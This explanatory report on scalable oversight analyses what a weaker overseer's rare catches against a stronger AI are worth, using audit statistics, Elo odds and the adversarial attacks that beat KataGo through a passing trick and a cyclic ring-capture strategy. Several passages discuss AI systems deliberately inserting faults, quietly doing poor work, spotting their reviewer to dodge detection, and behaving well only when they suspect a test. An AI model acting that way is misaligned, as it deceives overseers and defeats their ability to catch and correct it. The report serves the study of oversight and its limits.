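# What a weaker overseer's rare wins against a stronger AI system are worth

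## What it means for a weaker overseer to win

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that deals with checking AI systems that are better at their work than whoever checks them. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues used the term in 2016 for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight in training, and Bowman and colleagues used it in 2022 for supervising systems that might outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The later meaning has since grown to include oversight by AI systems. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. Much of the field looks for ways to make the weaker side succeed more often. This report is about what its successes are worth while they remain rare.

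Suppose a company employs a reviewer to check software written by an AI system that programs far better than the reviewer. Over a year, the system's work contains 1,000 faults, some of them mistakes and some perhaps deliberate. The reviewer reads all of it and notices 35 of the faults, or 3.5%. An otherwise weak Go program won the same share of its games against one superhuman opponent in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022).

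The value of a 3.5% catch rate depends on what the review is for. It is nearly worthless to anyone who counts on the review to keep faulty software out of use, since 965 of the 1,000 faults get through. But to an engineer who believed the system made no serious mistakes, 35 documented ones matter a great deal. And if the system has to get the same trick past the reviewer a hundred times, its chance of never being caught may be small, even though each attempt is very likely to succeed.

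AI developers already rely on checks that cover very little of the work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) observes that the leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including for safety evaluations. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates from the companies' disclosures that human staff review less than 0.01% of what internal AI agents do. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them.

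It is therefore generous to imagine a reviewer who reads everything. The share of faults caught depends on the audit rate, which is the share of a system's actions selected for careful review, and the detection rate, which is the chance that a review notices a fault when one is present. With a random audit rate of 0.01% and a detection rate of 3.5%, a reviewer would catch about three or four of every million faults. Real companies use monitors to select actions that look suspicious, rather than selecting at random, so the true share could be much higher if the monitors flag the actions that contain faults.

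### Overseer, overseen system, rare win

An overseer is a person or AI model that checks another system's behaviour. In this report, the overseer is always less capable than the system it checks, which is called the overseen system. A rare win occurs when the overseer, or any weaker player, beats the stronger system or finds a real flaw in what it did, which it usually fails to do.

The term "less capable" needs care because skill at a job can differ from skill at checking it. A reviewer who could never have written a program may still know exactly what the customer asked for. Engels and colleagues allow for this by giving every model two ratings for each task they study, one for overseeing and one for getting past an overseer.

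### Beating a system and finding a flaw

The definition of a rare win covers two kinds of success, and the important difference between them is how anyone knows the success was real.

The rules of a contest determine who wins. In Go, each player's score is computed from the stones and territory on the board at the end of the game, and the higher score wins, even if the winner did not understand the position or the loser is usually the better player. Engels and colleagues model oversight as the same kind of contest. A "Guard" plays against a "Houdini" that tries to get past it, and one of them wins each game.

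In ordinary review, there is no score to show whether an overseer who reports a flaw is right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) asks the reader to imagine a person trying to judge how good a move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, is. A move that looks like a blunder to the weaker player may be one, or it may rest on something the weaker player cannot see. If the move was sound, the player's objection is a false alarm.

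Some flaws are much easier to confirm than to find. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI-written legal contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify that the whole contract does what the client wanted, but if somebody points to a few suspect lines, a person can quickly judge whether they are defective. The overseer can be nearly as sure of a rare find in this kind of work as of a win at Go. When the work resembles the AlphaGo move, however, the overseer may be unable to tell its finds from its errors.

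*ReplayRCA* (2026), a test of AI supervisors that watch other AI agents, counts an intervention as a false alarm if the run would have succeeded without it. Outside a test, when a supervisor stops a run, there is usually no way to tell how it would have ended.

False alarms matter more as detection becomes rarer. Suppose the reviewer examines 2,000 pieces of work, of which 200 are faulty, and detects 3.5% of the faulty ones, or 7. If the reviewer also wrongly objects to 1% of the 1,800 sound pieces, that adds 18 false alarms, and only 7 of the 25 objections are correct. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a paper on getting more correct answers from language models for a fixed budget, shows that its method still helps with an unreliable checker so long as the checker's miss rate and false-alarm rate add up to less than 1. The reviewer misses 96.5% of faults, so meeting the same condition requires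 a false-alarm rate below 3.5%. At exactly 3.5%, the reviewer objects to sound and faulty work equally often, so an objection carries no information.

Calculating a figure like 3.5% requires knowing the total number of faults. The example stipulates 1,000, but in real review nobody knows the total, because missed faults go unrecorded. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting known flaws in the stream of work and counting how many get past every layer of checking. US airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds. Pistillo and colleagues caution that such tests plausibly overstate real detection, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

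### The odds of a single win

For contests there is a standard way to turn a difference in strength into a chance of winning. The Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess, gives each player a number. If the stronger player's rating exceeds the weaker player's by D points, the weaker player's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

The 10 and the 400 are historical conventions from chess. Their effect is that every additional 400 points multiplies the odds against the weaker player by ten. (Where a game allows draws, p is an expected score and a draw counts as half a win.)

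| Rating gap (D) | Weaker player's chance per game | About one win in |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24% | 4 games |
| 400 | 9.1% | 11 games |
| 800 | 0.99% | 101 games |
| 2,000 | 0.001% | 100,000 games |

Run backwards, the formula converts a win rate of 3.5% into a gap of about 576 points.

The weaker side's chance never reaches zero, but the lower rows of the table deserve less trust than the upper ones because they depend on the shape of the curve. Elo's original model used the normal distribution, which gives the weaker player about a 0.23% chance at a gap of 800 points, a quarter of the figure in the table, and about one in a trillion at 2,000. Weaker chess players have won more often than that model predicts, which is evidence for a curve with a thicker tail. Still, a few hundred games would not be enough to check the 2,000-point row, and a rating gap that large is an extrapolation with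 any curve.

### Many tries

One try in a hundred may be a poor bet, but a hundred tries are another matter. If the chance of success on one try is p, the chance of failure is 1 - p. If the tries are independent, the chance of failing n times in a row is (1 - p) multiplied by itself n times, and the chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

1 - (1 - p)^n

At p = 3.5%, the chance of at least one success is 30% in ten tries, 51% in twenty, and about 97% in a hundred. Over a hundred games, a player 800 points behind has a 63% chance of winning at least once, and a player 2,000 points behind has a 0.1% chance.

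The value of a rare win depends largely on whether repeated tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chance of success on the next. For example, two reviewers might each catch 3.5% of faults on a single reading. The first has a 3.5% chance of noticing any given fault on each reading, regardless of earlier readings. The second always notices one type of fault, which makes up 3.5% of the total, and never notices any other. If each has a hundred readings to find one randomly chosen fault, the first has a 97% chance of finding it. The second still has a 3.5% chance, because a fault missed on the first reading will be missed on all the others.

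If they instead read a hundred unrelated faults once each, both have about a 97% chance of noticing at least one. Repetition therefore helps the expert only when the faults differ, because a hundred copies of the same fault give the expert just one chance. A system that could identify its reviewer could avoid the faults that reviewer would notice.

Most real cases fall somewhere between the two reviewers. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, work out the general form for language models that make repeated attempts at mathematics problems, and for attackers who make repeated attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Each problem i has its own chance of success, p_i, and for that problem the formula above holds. For the whole collection one has to average the failures:

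1 - average of (1 - p_i)^n

The answer differs from the one the simple formula gives for the average p. Suppose half of all faults have a 6% chance of being noticed on each reading and the other half have a 1% chance. The average is again 3.5%, but a hundred readings now find 82% of the faults instead of 97%. Almost all the missed faults are in the harder half. Schaeffer and colleagues show that when a large enough share of problems have a chance of success close to zero, the average improves far more slowly than the result on any single problem.

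False alarms accumulate in the same way. If a reviewer with a 1% false-alarm rate reads the same sound program a hundred times, and the readings are again independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one objection. Getting at least one report is therefore very different from getting at least one win, and telling them apart requires a way to confirm reports.

### Average and worst case

Win rates and detection rates are averages, so they can hide how a system behaves at its worst. Average-case performance is how well a system does across the situations it ordinarily meets. Worst-case performance is how well it does in the situation least favourable to it, which an opponent may have set up on purpose.

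Suppose two systems each fail once in 10,000 ordinary tasks. The first fails at random. The second fails only on one recognisable kind of task, which makes up one ten-thousandth of the ordinary workload, and it fails on that kind every time. No test on ordinary work would distinguish the two systems, but an opponent who can choose the tasks would beat the second every time and the first only rarely.

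In game theory, a player's exploitability measures how badly it does against the opponent best suited to beating it. It is the difference between that opponent's expected result against the player and the result the opponent could secure against perfect play. Wang and colleagues note that researchers can compute exploitability exactly for some small games but not for Go, which has roughly 10^172 possible positions. Any opponent that researchers do find gives a lower bound on the player's exploitability, because a better opponent may exist.

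Elo ratings cannot represent exploitability because they place every player on a single scale. If A is rated above B and B above C, the formula makes A the favourite against C. But real play can be non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. An opponent built to exploit one champion may beat it regularly and still lose to beginners, as happened in Go. No set of Elo ratings for the champion, the exploiter and a beginner can fit those results.

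A win rate such as 3.5% can therefore mean different things depending on how the overseer won. If a reviewer was checking ordinary work, the rate measures how much of the system's usual faultiness the reviewer can see. If a player was searching for the system's weak point, the rate describes the worst case only incompletely, because a better search might have produced more wins.

### Four uses for a rare win

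A rare win might be useful in four ways. It can provide evidence, since one confirmed flaw proves that the system is flawed, however well it performs on average. It can serve as detection, because someone can stop or undo each fault that is caught, and the catches may add up over many checks. The prospect of a win can deter, if even a small chance of being caught gives a system, or the people responsible for it, a reason to behave. Finding a flaw can also be the first step in fixing it, and perhaps others like it.

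## How weak players have beaten superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. A player who fills the last empty point touching an opponent's group captures the whole group and removes it from the board. The aim is to control more of the board than the opponent. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game.

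Computers overtook people at Go in 2016, when AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4-1. KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu published in 2019, is stronger than AlphaGo, and many players use it to practise and analyse their games. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues set out to beat it.

### How KataGo chooses a move

Members of the same research team wrote a plain-language account, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023), which compares the two main parts of a superhuman Go program to intuition and simulation.

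KataGo's intuition comes from a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples. For any board position, the network assigns a probability to each possible next move and estimates the chance of winning. The simulation is a tree search. Starting from the current position, KataGo tries out possible continuations, using the network to decide which to pursue and how good they look, and then plays the move the search favours. The number of positions it examines before each move is its number of visits, and more visits make it stronger.

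KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its network learns to predict which move the search will choose and which side will win. As the network improves, it makes the search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from. By the time of the attack, KataGo's training had taken about 57 million games and at least 15,881 GPU-days, equivalent to running one V100 graphics processor for 43 years.

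Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's network plays like a weak professional without search, and that KataGo is superhuman beyond 128 visits. They put its Elo rating at about 4,500 with 512 visits, when the top-ranked human player was rated 3,845.

In self-play, each side benefits from the other's mistakes, so easily found weaknesses tend to disappear. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. This gave some reason to expect that a program trained this way would be hard to exploit, but real self-play trains a program only on the kinds of position that arise when two copies of it play each other.

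### Training the adversary

In this research, the program trained to find a weakness is called the adversary, and the stronger program it plays against is called the victim. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player, and its advantage came from how it trained.

The adversary played all its training games against copies of KataGo whose networks did not change in response to the games. The researchers trained it only on its own turns so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its network was much smaller than KataGo's and began with random settings, so it started with no Go skill.

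The researchers also changed how the adversary searched for moves. KataGo's search predicts the opponent's moves with KataGo's own network, which makes sense in self-play but is a mistake against a very different player. The adversary's search used its own network for its own turns and KataGo's network for KataGo's turns. This required what Wang and colleagues call grey-box access, meaning that they could submit any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but did not use its numerical weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access.

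The adversary's predictions were imperfect because the main version of the attack used KataGo's network without simulating its search, so it tended to underestimate an opponent that was searching. Simulating the search made the predictions more accurate, but required too much compute to be practical when KataGo used many visits.

A network with random settings would lose almost every game against the finished KataGo and have few wins to learn from. The researchers therefore started with an early, weak version of KataGo as the victim, which they could do because the project publishes networks from throughout its training. They switched to a harder victim each time the adversary won often enough, at first 50% of its games and later 75%. The 28 stages used successively later networks without search, then gave the last network more and more search, up to 131,072 visits. The adversary could learn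 something even from defeats, because its network also practised predicting details such as which player would end up owning each point.

The strongest adversary was a weak Go player, but training it took about a million games and 2,223 GPU-days, or about six years on a single GPU. That was just under 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing, won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

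### The passing trick

The first weakness the method found took much less compute to exploit. An adversary trained for 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of KataGo's total, won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search.

This adversary secured one corner of the board and let KataGo spread over the rest. It placed a few stones inside KataGo's area and then passed. KataGo, apparently far ahead, passed too, which ended the game. Two human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were doomed and awarded the area to KataGo. Under the automatic scoring rules, however, an empty region counted for a player only if it bordered that player's stones and no others. The adversary's few stones therefore cancelled most of KataGo's territory, while its own corner counted in full.

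In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by about 134 points when it was one move away from losing by about 86.

Some Go players doubted that this was a real weakness, since the attack worked only under computer rules. That objection is fair if the question is how well KataGo plays Go as people play it. But KataGo had trained under these rules, and the researchers had configured it to play by them with its optional human-style features switched off. The attack also stopped working when KataGo used 32 or more visits, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against a version that the researchers had patched to stop it from passing too early.

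They then repeated the whole training process against the patched program, and the second adversary found a more serious flaw.

### The cyclic attack

The adversary begins by building a small group of stones that seems certain to be captured. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside. If KataGo does not respond in time, the ring runs out of adjacent empty points and the adversary captures all of it, which is usually enough to decide the game.

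In one game that an expert on the team analysed, the adversary began the inner group on move 20 and started to encircle the ring on move 74. KataGo could still have saved the ring and won easily until move 189. The expert thought that even someone who had played Go for a few months might have found a rescuing move. In games like this, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the end, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

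Wu's suggested explanation is that information about a group spreads through the network roughly as if it were moving from stone to stone. On a ring, it can return to where it started, and the network may be unable to detect this. The network would then count the same empty points several times and greatly overestimate the ring's safety.

The researchers found some support for this idea by comparing pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones. The ring was closed in one position and broken in the other, but the score and the best next moves were almost the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. This shows that the closed ring matters, though it does not prove that double counting is the reason. Such rings are rare in normal play, so KataGo had little opportunity to correct the error through self-play.

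The adversary examined 600 positions before each move in all the games below, far fewer than KataGo did in the last three rows.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures are rough because each comes from 50 games. A result of 72% in 50 games is compatible with a true rate from the high 50s to the low 80s. Even a rate in the high 50s would be remarkable, since 10 million visits can take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

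The adversary's games tended to end in a huge win or a huge loss. In eight sample games on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it played KataGo at 10 million visits. It won six by between 89.5 and 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5. The losses were large because the adversary had already given away most of the board by the time the capture failed.

More search helps KataGo. In ten positions where it had made a losing move at 1,600 visits, 500,000 visits were enough for it to find a winning move in eight. But the adversary trained against heavier search set deeper traps, in which the decisive mistake came more moves before the capture. The researchers chose five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, each with a last chance for it to win. Even with a billion visits per position, it chose a losing move in all five.

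### Stronger than KataGo, weaker than a novice

Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a Go novice, played two games against the adversary that could beat KataGo. According to *Human games*, another page of the project's website, he won them by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points in each of two more games. The team also let the public play the cyclic adversary on an online Go server for a month. After more than 2,300 games, the server ranked it at about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

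The results are non-transitive, like those of rock-paper-scissors: the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the world's best professionals, and a novice beats the adversary.

Elo ratings predict these results badly. The adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 points, which would put its rating above 5,100. The best human player would be expected to beat it in fewer than one game in 1,000, but a novice played it twice and won both games.

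The adversary's record against KataGo reflects one specialised ability rather than general skill, which resolves the contradiction. The adversary can steer a particular program into a kind of position that the program misjudges. Strength is usually transitive because the abilities that win against one opponent also help against others, but this ability does not help against a novice who sees that the ring is in danger or never builds one.

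Wang and colleagues treat this pattern as a test of whether they had found an attack. If the adversary had also beaten the novice, it might simply have been a better Go player than KataGo. They acknowledge that the comparison has one flaw, since the adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's moves when it played people. They doubt that a better model of the human player would have changed the outcome, because the adversary transferred poorly even between different versions of KataGo.

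Czarnecki and colleagues proposed in 2020 that games like Go become more transitive as players become more skilled, which would make intransitive results unlikely at KataGo's level. The cyclic attack is a clear exception to this pattern.

### From program to person

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied records of the adversary's games and learned to carry out the cyclic attack without a computer's help. Pelrine then won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo and the strongest program then available on the same Go server. In the remaining game, Pelrine captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

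Pelrine also beat JBXKata005 after giving it a nine-stone handicap, which let the program start with nine stones on the board. A human professional with that advantage would be virtually certain to beat any opponent. Others have since used cyclic attacks against several leading Go programs.

A person could learn the cyclic attack because it exploits the program's flaw through a general plan that a player can explain, adapt to a new position and teach to somebody else. Some other attacks on neural networks depend on exact patterns that look meaningless to people, such as faint static that makes an image classifier mislabel a picture.

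### Results against other programs

The adversary also played two superhuman programs that it had never trained against. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Leela Zero could use up to 40,000 visits per move, and ELF OpenGo used 80,000.

The adversary was at a disadvantage in these games because its search still used KataGo's network to predict replies from programs that often chose different moves. Its low win rates therefore reflect both how well the attack fitted its new targets and how vulnerable they were. Pelrine, who could adjust the plan during a game, won six of nine games against Leela Zero. Leela Zero used only 4,096 visits in those games, so this result is not directly comparable with the adversary's, but Pelrine also beat it at 100,000 visits.

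With so few wins, the 95% confidence intervals for the adversary's win rate are wide, from about 3% to 12% against Leela Zero and from about 1% to 8% against ELF OpenGo. Gleave and colleagues say that the best human players would struggle to win 1% of games against these programs. The adversary won five of its 142 games against ELF OpenGo, or 3.5%. If its true chance of winning each game had been 1%, it would have won five or more less than 2% of the time, so luck is unlikely to explain this novice-level player's results.

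Timbers and colleagues (2022), a separate team at DeepMind, found that a similar method worked on a copy of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo. They reported win rates of 90% against it without search and 65% at 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that this victim's strength was between that of a top-300 human player and slightly superhuman, so the result is less striking than the one against KataGo. But it shows that this kind of method can work for other researchers and against another program.

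### Winning with a head start

A weaker player can also win because the rules of the match make up for the difference in strength. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2-1 in Seoul.

Shin played Black in every game and started with two stones on the board. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, puts this advantage at about 17 points. Shin had five hours of thinking time per game, followed by a 30-second countdown for each move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute while Shin was thinking, so in a game of 290 moves it could compute for at most about 48 minutes.

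| Game | Date | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July 2026 | KataGo won by resignation | 245 |
| 2 | 19 July 2026 | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 |
| 3 | 21 July 2026 | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

Shin lost the first game heavily after KataGo played an unexpected early move, according to *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (천, 2026) in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. He had hoped to win all three games, but now thought that even one win would be difficult.

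For the second game Shin chose a long, complicated opening that settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo fought back in the middle of the game, and Shin admitted afterwards to having thought at one point that the game was lost. The lead held through nearly five hours of play. (Korean reports give 290 moves for this game, while 羊城晚报 gives 299.)

The third game went more smoothly. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), which cites the Yonhap news agency, the middle game had no fierce fighting, in line with Shin's stated plan to avoid battles and hold territory. Shin did attack on move 80, but used the attack to build a large area that later became secure territory. After that, Shin counted the score repeatedly and played safely to the end.

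Avoiding fights suited the handicap. Shin had a lead of about 17 points and could win by losing fewer points than that over the rest of the game. A stronger player can gain the most points at once by calculating better in a complicated fight.

The match reports describe territory and careful counting and don't mention a captured ring, so Shin apparently won without the cyclic attack. His opening leaves a small doubt about whether some other weakness played a part, because it was a variation of Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, a family of openings that Wang and colleagues list among the known problems for Go programs. But Wu had dealt with the problem in KataGo by adding a large collection of these variations to its training, and Shin reportedly chose the opening to reduce the space left to play for.

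观察者网 also gives Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start of the third game. Figures like this normally come from a Go program, which estimates how often a player of its own strength would win from the position, not how often a human would beat KataGo. The South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo pointed out that KataGo had been overwhelmingly successful against professionals with the same two-stone handicap, and most observers had expected Shin to lose the match. Three games are too few to say how often Shin would win under these conditions.

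PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called Shin the first person to defeat KataGo. That can be true only of official matches, since Pelrine had beaten it in 2022. Shin, the world's best player, needed a two-stone head start to win two games out of three by ordinary means, whereas Pelrine could give a KataGo-based program a nine-stone head start and still win by exploiting its blind spot.

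### What made the attack possible

Wang and colleagues' adversary had five advantages, several of which an overseer of an AI system may lack. The victim was frozen, the adversary could query it and retry without limit, the score of each game was certain, and losing carried no penalty.

The victim was frozen, so a weakness the adversary found in one game was still there in the next. An opponent that changed after every few defeats would have been much harder to learn from. The adversary had also fitted itself closely to its target. When the researchers later retrained it to beat a newer version of KataGo that Wu had tried to repair, the adversary's win rate against the original version fell from 97.3% to 56%.

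Unlimited retries mattered because success came late. The adversary trained for 545 million steps. After around 220 million, it consistently beat KataGo without search but won almost none of its games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. It still struggled against KataGo with search until nearly 500 million steps. An attacker limited to a few thousand games, or one who judged the method by its early results against 4,096 visits, would have concluded that it did not work.

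Researchers could tolerate this long run of defeats because a failed attempt used only computing time and harmed nobody. KataGo did not treat an opponent differently for repeatedly building strange groups, and it could not decline a game.

The adversary could query KataGo to predict its moves. The adversary's results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo give some idea of how it performs when its predictions come from a program other than its opponent, though they also reflect differences between the opponents.

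Because the score was certain, the adversary always got correct feedback on whether an attempt had succeeded. The researchers did not know about the weakness with rings until the training had found it.

These conditions were not enough on their own. KataGo had been public since 2019, and anyone could download a fixed version for free, then query it and play it as often as they liked. But as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. Finding them took a program designed to search for them and a large amount of computing.

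To use the cyclic attack, Pelrine needed only the records of games that the adversary had already won, not queries to the victim's network or a million practice games.

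## What a rare win shows that an average hides

ELF OpenGo won 137 of its 142 games against the adversary, so on average it was much stronger. Tony Wang has argued that its five losses are enough to show that it has a flaw. He compares the adversary's 3.5% win rate with the rate expected from the adversary's general skill at Go.

Under the Elo formula, a player who wins 3.5% of games is about 576 points weaker than the opponent. When Tony Wang made the comparison, the world's top-ranked human was rated 3,828. A player who won 3.5% of games against that person would be rated about 3,250, among the 250 best in the world. ELF OpenGo is stronger than any human, so winning 3.5% of games against it by ordinary means would take at least a top professional, whereas the adversary loses to a novice.

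A novice is probably more than 2,000 points weaker than a superhuman program, and at a gap of 2,000 points the formula gives the weaker player about one win in 100,000 games. At that rate, the chance of even one win in 142 games is about 0.14%, and the chance of five or more is about one in 20 quadrillion. The second figure relies on the formula at a gap so large that nobody has checked it there, but even if a novice could win one game in 1,000, five or more wins would happen only about once in 2.5 million 142-game matches.

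Something other than general skill must therefore explain the wins. If a leading professional had won 3.5% of games against ELF OpenGo, that would have been unremarkable. A low win rate points to a flaw in the stronger system when it is far higher than the weaker player's ability predicts.

### Telling a flaw from luck

A strong player can lose a game through an accident that never recurs. Suppose again that a novice would win once in 1,000 games against a program that has no special weakness. Over 142 games, the novice would have a 13% chance of winning at least once, so one win would prove little. The chance of two or more wins is 0.9%, and the chance of three or more is 0.04%.

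These figures hold only if the games are separate trials. An opponent who replayed the moves from one game a program had lost might win a hundred times and have no more evidence of a general weakness than after the first win. The adversary's wins did not depend on replaying a fixed sequence of moves.

The adversary also beat Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo the same way it beat KataGo, by capturing a ring of stones. This pattern is slightly weaker evidence against luck than it seems, because the adversary aims for a ring in every game, so even its lucky wins would often involve one. The pattern is more useful for making predictions. If a program misjudges rings, it should also misjudge them in positions that a tester sets up by hand, where luck plays no part. The comparison of open and closed rings tested this, and many versions of KataGo failed.

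If an attack also works against other systems, that helps rule out a quirk of one program. The adversary never trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo, yet it beat both. Tony Wang also pointed to test positions with rings that two strong Chinese programs, Golaxy and FineArt, appeared to misjudge, although the team had not confirmed this at the time. Misjudging a prepared position is weaker evidence than losing a game, since an opponent may be unable to reach that position in play. Transfer also doesn't identify the cause, because these programs share both a type of neural network and a reliance on self-play, and either could be responsible.

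An overseer who finds a fault in an AI system's work can look for the same kinds of evidence. One confirmed fault proves only that this piece of work was faulty. To show that the system has a weakness, the overseer would need to see the fault recur on fresh tasks or work out what triggers it.

### Finding something and finding nothing

Bayes' rule gives how far the result of a search should change someone's mind about whether a flaw exists. It multiplies the prior odds that the flaw exists by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of that result if the flaw exists divided by its chance if the flaw doesn't.

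Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has a particular flaw, and the available search has a 3.5% chance of finding the flaw if it is there. An empty result is 96.5% likely if the system has the flaw and certain if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.965. If the search finds nothing, the odds of the flaw fall from 1:1 to 0.965:1, and its probability falls only from 50% to 49%.

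If the search reports the flaw and false alarms are impossible, the flaw certainly exists. If the search reports a flaw 1% of the time when none exists, the likelihood ratio for a report is 3.5% divided by 1%, or 3.5. A report then raises the probability that the flaw exists from 50% to 78%.

| False-alarm rate | Probability of a flaw after a report | Probability after no report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 49.1% |
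| 0.1% | 97.2% | 49.1% |
| 1% | 77.8% | 49.4% |
| 3.5% | 50% | 50% |

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would take 49 independent searches that found nothing to cancel out a single report. A method that usually fails can therefore still be worth using, because its successes are informative even though its failures reveal almost nothing.

The starting odds matter too. If the overseer had thought the flaw only 1% likely, the same report would raise the probability to 3.4%. The overseer would need to confirm the report or get a second one from somebody whose errors are independent of the first reporter's. Starting from even odds, two independent reports bring the probability to 92%. But if two weak Go players object to the same move by AlphaGo because neither can see its point, the second objection adds very little.

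In Go, a win can't be reported by mistake, because the score shows who won. The equivalent of a false alarm is a lucky win, which would have happened even if the program had no special weakness. Tony Wang's argument therefore depends heavily on how often a novice would be expected to win.

If empty searches are independent, each one is further evidence against a flaw. With no false alarms, 20 of them lower the probability of a flaw from 50% to 33%, and 100 lower it to about 3%. But suppose the search always finds one type of flaw, which accounts for 3.5% of the possibilities, and never finds any other type. The first empty search then lowers the probability to 49%, and the next 99 don't change it.

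### No failures in 300 tests

Often there is no particular flaw in question, only a series of tests that the system has passed. If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 - p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit on the failure rate:

p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a system passes 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 1%, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. The limit is not an estimate of the true rate, which could be zero. It also doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, since that chance depends on how likely a higher rate seemed before the tests.

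A limit of 1% is not very reassuring for a widely used system, because it allows 10,000 failures over a million uses. To bring the limit down to one failure in a million, a developer would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the tester notices only 3.5% of them, a clean record on 300 tests puts an upper limit of about 1% on the rate of noticed failures, but the true rate could be as high as 28%. Lowering the limit on the true rate to 1% would take about 8,600 tests with no reported failures.

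### Reassurance about Anthropic's models

Companies and outside evaluators already rely partly on the absence of known failures. In March, the AI evaluator METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's assessment that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. METR would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is better evidence against conspicuous failures than against hidden ones, since a model that quietly did poor work on purpose might not cause a recognisable incident.

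Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers newer models. One of its main claims is that these models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company does not know about. (Misalignment means that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend.) Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an analysis of how it trained the new models, and an assessment of their behaviour. From any one of these alone, Anthropic concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them justifies a stronger conclusion to the extent that they are independent. Their agreement is weaker evidence if the same hidden problem could escape all four.

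In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

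Their doubt concerns the likelihood ratio. If Anthropic's tests would probably have given reassuring results even if the risk were higher, those results should barely change anyone's estimate of the risk. Evidence that a model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe can be reassuring even if nobody knows the model's aims. But that evidence goes out of date sooner, since each new model may be more capable.

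The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Some examples Anthropic left out of the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A year before, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had raised the related concern that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could have misaligned reasoning without the evaluations making it obvious. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its August report that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes, and a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass any number of them.

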